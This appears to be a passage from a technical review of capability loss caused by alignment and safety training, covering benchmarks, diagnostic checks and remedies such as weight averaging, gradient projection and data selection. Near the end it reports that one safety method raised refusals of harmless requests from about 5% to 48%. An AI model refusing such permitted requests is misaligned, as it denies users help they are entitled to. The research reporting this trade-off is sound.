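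Most of the routing loss came from wrong choices among the five valid labels, so it was not an artefact of this kind. Midway through training, the model gave invalid labels to nearly 20% of requests, often inventing them from the content of the question, as in "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". That share later fell to 11%, and accuracy recovered slightly, from 59% to 64%. But the share of requests that received a valid but wrong label kept rising, to 26%. Restricting the model to the valid labels would prevent the inventions but not these errors. The total score alone would have shown the partial recovery but not the rise in wrong choices.

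### What accuracy tests leave out

Even an accuracy test scored without error covers only part of what users rely on. Thede and colleagues built CapTrack from 28 existing benchmarks, with 52 measures and about 19,300 test items. Besides accuracy, it measures how well a model handles rephrased questions and other languages, how much of the needed information its answers include, and how long and heavily formatted they are. It also tests tool use, consistency over several turns of a conversation, work with long documents, and citations. Another language model judges 14 of the measures, and the results varied little when Thede and colleagues compared ten judges.

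They trained seven instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, further on legal or medical material and used CapTrack to measure the changes. They report each change relative to the original model's score, so a 10% fall from a score of 80 is eight points.

One of the models, Qwen3-Next-80B, would have passed an ordinary check after training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

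The losses after SFT on legal data differed greatly between families of models:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the needed information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Attempting tasks with incomplete instructions | −17.5% | −54.9% | little change |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
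| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Llama's knowledge and skills score fell less than any other measure in the table. A team that had learned from Gemma to watch only knowledge scores would have missed the larger drop in instruction following when it switched to Llama.

DPO did much less damage than SFT. When Thede and colleagues used the same amount of data and the same settings for both, the average decline was 2.7% after DPO and 12.7% after SFT. Running DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage, reducing Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. This fits the earlier evidence that the main danger is another round of SFT on a finished model. But after DPO, performance in other languages still fell by about 9% in the affected models, and Llama's refusals of unsafe requests fell by 7%.

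Some of these changes may be improvements. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers, and declining a task that lacks essential details can be sensible. A team would therefore have to decide which of the 52 measures matter to its users.

Thede and colleagues trained the models mainly to adapt them to a profession rather than to align them. The legal material does not seem to have caused the losses, however, because general instruction and preference data did not consistently reduce them. They also found no consistent benefit from size, whereas Harmon and colleagues' larger models usually forgot less. The two studies measured different things, and Thede and colleagues had only two or three sizes in each family. Like ordinary tests, CapTrack compares average scores on each measure, so it can miss losses that are offset by equal gains.

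### Whether a lost skill is suppressed or erased

When a test does reveal a loss, the remedy depends on whether training erased the skill or only constrained the model's behaviour, which is how *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the alignment tax. Several checks help to show which happened.

The cheapest is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. The original model has to get the same examples, because examples improve most models' scores and the improvement could otherwise pass for recovery. The share of the loss that disappears is

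$$R=1-\frac{G_{\mathrm{with}}}{G_{\mathrm{without}}}$$

where $G$ is the gap between the original and the aligned model, with or without examples. If $R$ is close to 1, the aligned model probably still has the skill and needed help to use it. For the InstructGPT model trained with pretraining data, $R$ is about 84% on DROP but only about 30% on French-to-English translation, so more of the translation loss may be lasting.

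Harmon and colleagues saw a similar recovery in models with extra pretraining on code. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when asked questions in a plain chat format. A model asked who was president might answer and then continue with code that contained further answers, which made it hard to tell which answer to score. The apparent forgetting was much smaller when the prompt included solved examples.

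A tester can also reword the prompt, specify the required format, or sample many answers to see whether a correct one ever appears. Sampling is informative only for open-ended questions, because ten random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time.

If the model's weights are available, a tester can look at probabilities instead of finished answers. One measure is perplexity on text from pretraining:

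$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If perplexity on French text has barely changed, the model has probably kept most of its French. A rise is harder to interpret because alignment training changes how a model continues text of any kind, so the tester should compare the rise on French with the rise on unrelated text.

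Comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers is even more informative. In Yuan's extraction task, the correct answers became slightly less probable during training, but wrong answers with a different section or company lost at least twice as much log probability in all eight runs. The correct answers therefore became more probable relative to these wrong ones, which fits the model's steady accuracy.

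Probabilities can also reveal changes that accuracy misses. The correct JSON calls became about a third as probable per token, but accuracy fell by less than four points. The correct routing labels became about a quarter as probable, and routing accuracy fell by 30 points. The fall in probability is therefore a poor guide to how many answers a model will get wrong. Yuan compared right and wrong answers only for extraction, so it is unknown whether the routing skill was suppressed or erased.

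The most direct check is to retrain the model briefly on some of the questions it now fails and test it on the rest, as in the experiment with fictitious biographies. This works well for separate facts but less well for a skill such as routing, which a model might learn from scratch in a few steps. For skills, the tester needs to compare how fast the aligned model relearns the skill with how fast a model that never had it learns it.

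If any of these checks restores the score on questions that the check could not have taught the model to answer, the skill has survived. If none does, the skill may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Even a suppressed skill is a loss to users until the developer restores it, because few users will know to put solved examples in their prompts.

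## Can the loss be prevented, and at what price?

Practitioners weigh the risk of losing ability against the compute and time needed to prevent it, so those requirements matter as much as the size of the loss. Several remedies reduce the loss in small models. The least demanding needs no training, while others more than double the training time. None protects every ability, and some undo part of the safety gained in training.

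Preventing the loss can also make training more complex. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple and reduces general ability only slightly. Its method adds synthetic alignment data to pretraining, so a team that downloads a finished model can't use it. Such a team also can't mix the original pretraining text into later training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, because it doesn't have that text.

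### Averaging the weights

A team can keep the weights from before alignment, $\theta_0$, and mix them with the aligned weights, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

If alignment moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the averaged weight is 0.52.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, borrowed model averaging from research on how models cope with unfamiliar data. They aligned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, by repeatedly sampling several answers, picking the one with the highest reward and training on it. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got worse. Stopping early, using LoRA or penalising movement away from the starting model protected these abilities but lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of these methods. It also beat mixing in pretraining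 text on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much of that text as alignment data.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$. At that value, their formula as written keeps only a fifth of the change that alignment training made, so their finding of no alignment loss is surprising. A team should try several ratios instead of copying this one.

They also devised a version with different ratios for the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, an aligned model based on Mistral-7B, this version raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%.

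Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, also found benefits in newer models when they mixed the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. They focused mainly on calibration, which instruction tuning had damaged in all seven Gemma and Qwen models they list. In Gemma-3-27B, the calibration error on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while accuracy fell by less than two points.

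For the two larger Gemma models, the best mixtures of base and instruction-tuned weights were over four points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the instruction-tuned versions, and better calibrated. For Llama, a mixture with 70% instruction-tuned weights scored 33.0% on GPQA, up from 29.1% before mixing, and its calibration error fell from 0.320 to 0.065. Hu and colleagues appear to have picked the best ratios on the same tests they report, which would inflate these results, but they say that an equal mixture generally worked well too. The mixtures were worse at following instructions, and they became more toxic as the share of base weights rose.

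Harmon and colleagues had less success with averaging on three 7-billion-parameter models trained for code or reasoning. Mixing in even a small share of the base model's weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker improved slightly overall but still forgot some answers. The researchers suspect that training had moved these models' weights too far for averaging to work.

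A toy example shows why the distance between two sets of weights could matter when averaging them. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn and should return the input unchanged. The weights (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.83) both work, and so does their average, because its product is about 1.01. The weights (−1, −1) also work, but averaging them with (1, 1) gives (0, 0), and the model then returns zero for every input. Averaging is therefore more likely to work after a short round of preference training than after long training on reasoning or code, which can move the weights further.

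Averaging weights takes no GPU time, but testing each mixture does. The tests have to cover safety, because mixing in older weights can weaken it. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites experiments in which common merging methods produced highly misaligned models even from individually safe ones.

### Projecting updates away from general skills

Averaging reverses part of every change, whether or not the change did any damage. Orthogonal gradient projection removes only the part of each training step that would affect chosen general skills. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe a version called OGPSA. (They are a different team from the one behind *SAVeR²*.)

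At regular intervals, the software measures the gradient on small samples of general data, meaning the direction in which the model's error on those samples rises fastest. It converts these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, $u_1,\dots,u_m$. It then subtracts from each safety gradient, $g_s$, the part that lies along them:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\langle g_s,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

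Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety gradient is (3, −1), the gradient for general skills is (0, 2), and the step size is 0.1. The only protected direction is then (0, 1), so the projection changes the safety gradient to (3, 0). Multiplying a step by an error's gradient, weight by weight, and adding the results gives an estimate of how much the step changes that error.

| Update | Change in the two weights | Change in safety error | Change in general error |
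|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.3, +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Projected | −0.3, 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

The projected step keeps 90% of the progress on safety and does not harm general skills. If the safety gradient were (1, −3) instead, projection would leave (1, 0) and keep only 10% of the progress. The method works best when safety training can succeed without moving the model far along the protected directions.

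The estimates hold only for small steps, and the protected directions change as the weights move. Sun, Zhang and colleagues therefore updated the directions every five steps in DPO. When they computed them only once, the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was no better than after ordinary DPO.

They trained two instruction-tuned models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT and then DPO, and compared several remedies. In the table, "safety" is the score on StrongReject, a test with harmful requests, and "instructions" is the IFEval score. The "general data" version added 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation.

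| Version | Qwen2.5-7B: safety | Qwen: instructions | Qwen: MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: safety | Llama: instructions | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| With LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 99.9 | 16.8 | 61.2 |
| With general data | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
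| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Projection restored almost all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions without making it less safe on this test. It restored 60% of what Llama had lost and lowered Llama's safety score by five points. Averaging restored more of Llama's ability but lowered its safety score by 17 points.

LoRA did by far the most damage, so training only a small number of additional weights doesn't guarantee a small loss. However, reasoning models lost little ability when other researchers used LoRA to train them on refusals.

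Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that projection raises Qwen's average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%. The published scores show that this gain is the average relative change over ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. Most of the 8.8-point improvement comes from SimpleQA, where Qwen scored 3.3% originally, 0.5% after ordinary training and 3.0% with projection. The recovery in instruction following is better evidence that the method works.

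Projection takes moderately more time and memory than SFT alone. In one comparison, SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes (about 60% longer), and SFT with general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection needs extra memory because each protected direction has as many numbers as the model has trainable weights. At two bytes per number, two directions for a model with 7 billion trainable weights take up about 28 gigabytes.

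A team also has to decide which skills to protect, because the method can miss a skill that nobody thought to include. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only helpfulness data, the SimpleQA score recovered much less than when they also used truthfulness data. They got generally similar results with smaller Qwen models but tested nothing above 8 billion weights. All of these results come from the method's inventors.

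### Choosing less damaging preference data

A team can also reduce the damage before training starts, by leaving out some of its data. Kim and colleagues give each preference pair a risk score with three parts:

$$s=\tilde s_{\mathrm{margin}}+\tilde s_{\mathrm{length}}+\lambda\,\tilde s_{\mathrm{similarity}}$$

The tildes mean that each part runs from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last one.

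- The margin score is high when the starting model strongly favours either answer. It compares the average log probability per token of the preferred and rejected answers. For Llama, a margin of +0.4 counts as 0.3 before scaling and a margin of −0.4 counts as only 0.1, because pairs that the model already ordered correctly did more damage.
- The length score is high when one answer is much longer than the other.
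- The similarity score is high when the pair shares much of its vocabulary with general tests of knowledge, reasoning, code and mathematics. Kim and colleagues found that such pairs taught the model less about the preferences.

The method, BALIGN, keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. Kim and colleagues tried it with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives their results for training on harmlessness, in percentage points. "Preference gain" is the increase in the share of test pairs where the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

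| Training data | Llama: ability lost | Llama: preference gain | Qwen: ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, almost all of the protection came from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the data prevented 4.3 points of loss, and careful selection prevented only another 0.15. Selection mattered more for alignment, where BALIGN's pairs produced a larger gain than the full data set did.

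The margin score identifies the most damaging data. When Kim and colleagues sorted pairs by margin, the riskiest fifth lowered Llama's general ability by 3.5 points, compared with less than one point for each of the other groups. A team that needs to keep most of its data could therefore discard only the riskiest pairs.

Scoring the pairs takes at most one pass through the starting model and no training, and the smaller data set shortens the training that follows. A team may still have to tune the method, because Kim and colleagues searched for the best settings and chose different ones for the two models.

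The results don't show whether safety held in practice. A model can assign a higher probability to a harmless answer than to a harmful one and still write something harmful when a user asks. Kim and colleagues also drew their tuning and test questions from the same five benchmarks, so the method might protect other abilities less well. These results all come from one team, but any team can check the simplest finding with little compute by training on a random 5% of its own pairs.

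### Rewriting safety data in the model's own style

Most of s1.1-7B's capability loss from DirectRefusal disappeared when the model was trained on examples it had rephrased in its own words. Xie and colleagues had it rewrite the reasoning and the final answer separately. If a rewrite was too long, or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text.

With R1-ACT, rephrasing doubled the average reasoning score after training, from 21.1% to 42.3%, but this was still far below the original 57.8%. The method also worked on s1.1-32B:

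| Version of s1.1-32B | Reasoning | Average safety | Safety under disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| Trained on DirectRefusal | 47.0% | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| Trained on the rephrased version | 60.1% | 93.9% | 82.0% |

The last column covers WildJailbreak, a test that includes harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Rephrasing recovered about 60% of the lost reasoning but made the model almost ten points less safe on this test. A team that expects deliberate attacks might prefer the original data.

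Rewriting 1,000 examples requires the model to generate at most about ten million tokens, since Xie and colleagues capped each rewrite at 5,000 tokens. Most refusals are much shorter. Training takes longer only if the rewritten examples are longer than the originals.

Xie and colleagues also tried a version that needs only a single GPU, using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. After training on rephrased data, s1.1-7B was safe in 98.7% of cases and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its original score. If this result holds up, a team could make a small reasoning model much safer with almost no loss in reasoning.

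However, the comparison run may have had almost no effect. After the same training on unaltered data, the model had exactly the same scores on all three main safety tests as before it, so comparing against this run cannot establish that rephrasing made the difference. Scores can also vary widely between single runs. Two versions trained on 600 unaltered examples, apparently with the same settings, scored 16.4% and 29.0%. Xie and colleagues devised the method and ran all of these tests, so other teams should repeat the QLoRA experiment before relying on it.

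### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just generated, called on-policy data. In 2025, two teams independently found that this causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, improved the models on the training task with no noticeable loss elsewhere, including on two safety tests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually needed a high learning rate to reach similar scores, and then caused far more forgetting.

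The penalty for drifting from the starting model does not explain the difference, since removing it had little effect except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. How recently the answers were generated mattered more. SFT on answers from the original model still caused forgetting, but SFT on new answers generated at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it. This takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers at every step.

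Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers on the new task move from its original ones. They measure this distance by the KL divergence, weighted here by the starting model's probabilities:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi]=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training.

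Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. A model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so the shares might become 74%, 25% and 1%. SFT on examples that contain only B might lead to 0.5%, 98.5% and 1%. Both models are now right 99% of the time, but the distance from the original model (KL divergence, in nats) is 0.43 for the first and 3.15 for the second.

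This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the image model on SFT data designed to keep the distance as small as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. A team may therefore be able to keep using SFT if it chooses training answers close to those its model already gives. This would also help explain why Xie and colleagues' rephrased data did less damage.

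Their language experiments used only Qwen2.5-3B and covered mathematics, science and tool use. Neither team trained models for safety or human preferences. InstructGPT also learned from its own answers, yet RLHF still damaged some of its abilities. Its rewards came from a model of human preferences, which is less reliable than checking whether answers are correct. Harmon and colleagues compared released reasoning models and found that SFT and reinforcement learning led to similar amounts of forgetting. Those models differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the benefit can disappear in practice.

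*SAVeR²* applies reinforcement learning to safety. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples based on 100 harmful prompts, to teach it to assess requests before answering. During reinforcement learning, a second language model graded whether the first model's reasoning recognised the danger, whether the whole response was harmless, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the refusal offered useful alternatives. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but a grader's judgement of harmlessness is harder to verify than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

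The model also kept practising reasoning problems. If the safety gradient, $g_s$, conflicted with the reasoning gradient, $g_r$, the software corrected it:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min\big(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle\big)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

Unlike OGPSA, this correction does nothing when the gradients agree. If $g_s$ is (3, 1) and $g_r$ is (0, 2), one step can improve both safety and reasoning. *SAVeR²* leaves the safety gradient unchanged, while OGPSA would reduce it to (3, 0) and lose the gain in reasoning.

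| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Average ability | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 → 47.4% | 31.0 → 82.7% |
| 7B | 65.5 → 64.8% | 44.0 → 92.8% |
| 14B | 73.4 → 73.8% | 65.8 → 94.3% |

Average ability barely changed because gains on other tests offset the 7-billion-weight model's loss on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where its score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Leaving out the projection lowered the scores on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench by only 2.5 and 1.2 points.

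The model's average refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, from about 5% to 48% when it was trained without harmless examples and to 22% when it was trained with them.

*SAVeR²* is the most demanding remedy. Sun and colleagues used eight H200 GPUs for the small models and 1,024 specialised chips for the 671-billion-weight version, and they paid for GPT-4o to grade the responses. The two 2025 studies support learning from a model's own answers, but the results for the complete method come from its inventors. A small team could get part of the benefit more cheaply by generating fresh answers for each pass of SFT.

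### A budget for a small team

The example below estimates whether a small team should pay for tests, a remedy or both. A run fails if alignment training damages an ability users need. Every number in the table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| An engineer's time | $100 per hour |
| GPU time | $2 per GPU-hour |
| Tests before and after alignment (12 hours of work, 50 GPU-hours) | $1,300 |
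| Setting up one remedy (10 hours of work) | $1,000 |
| Repeating a failed run with a remedy (18 hours of work, 50 GPU-hours) | $1,900 |
| Chance of a failed run without a remedy | 20% |
| Chance of a failed run with a remedy | 10% |
| Share of failed runs that the tests catch | 80% |
| Cost of a failure discovered after release | $20,000 |

Some of these assumptions are based on evidence. DeepSeek priced R1's training at about $2 per GPU-hour. The 20% chance of failure comes from the code experiments, where one of the five instruction-tuned models clearly lost ability. The remedy's price excludes extra GPU time because projection added only 67 minutes to SFT, which would cost about $18 assuming eight GPUs.

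With tests, the expected cost is

$$T+p\,\big[cR+(1-c)L\big]$$

where $T$ is the cost of the tests, $p$ is the chance of a failed run, $c$ is the share of failures the tests catch, $R$ is the cost of repeating the run, and $L$ is the cost of a failure after release. The formula assumes that the repeated run succeeds. If the team tests first and uses a remedy only after a failed test, the expected cost is $1{,}300+0.2\times(0.8\times1{,}900+0.2\times20{,}000)$, or $2,404.

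The next table compares this plan with the alternatives and varies the assumed cost of a failure after release.

| Plan | Failure costs $5,000 | Failure costs $20,000 | Failure costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, no remedy | $1,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Remedy, no tests | $1,500 | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| Tests, remedy only after a failed test | $1,804 | $2,404 | $5,604 |
| Tests, and a remedy from the start | $2,552 | $2,852 | $4,452 |

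If a failure after release would cost less than about $10,000, it is cheapest to skip both the test and the remedy. Between roughly $10,000 and $42,000, the team should test first and pay for a remedy only if the test finds a loss. Above that, it should also use a remedy from the start.

The price of GPU time matters much less. Doubling it would raise the cost of testing first from $2,404 to $2,520, which would still be the cheapest plan when a failure costs $20,000. Most of the money pays for people's time, so a team with spare GPUs but a tight deadline may still be tempted to skip the tests.

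The cheapest option also depends on the chance of a failed run. If that chance were 5% without a remedy and 2.5% with one, doing neither would be cheapest even if a failure cost $20,000. A team can improve its estimate of the chance by recording the results of each alignment run, but only after running the tests a few times.
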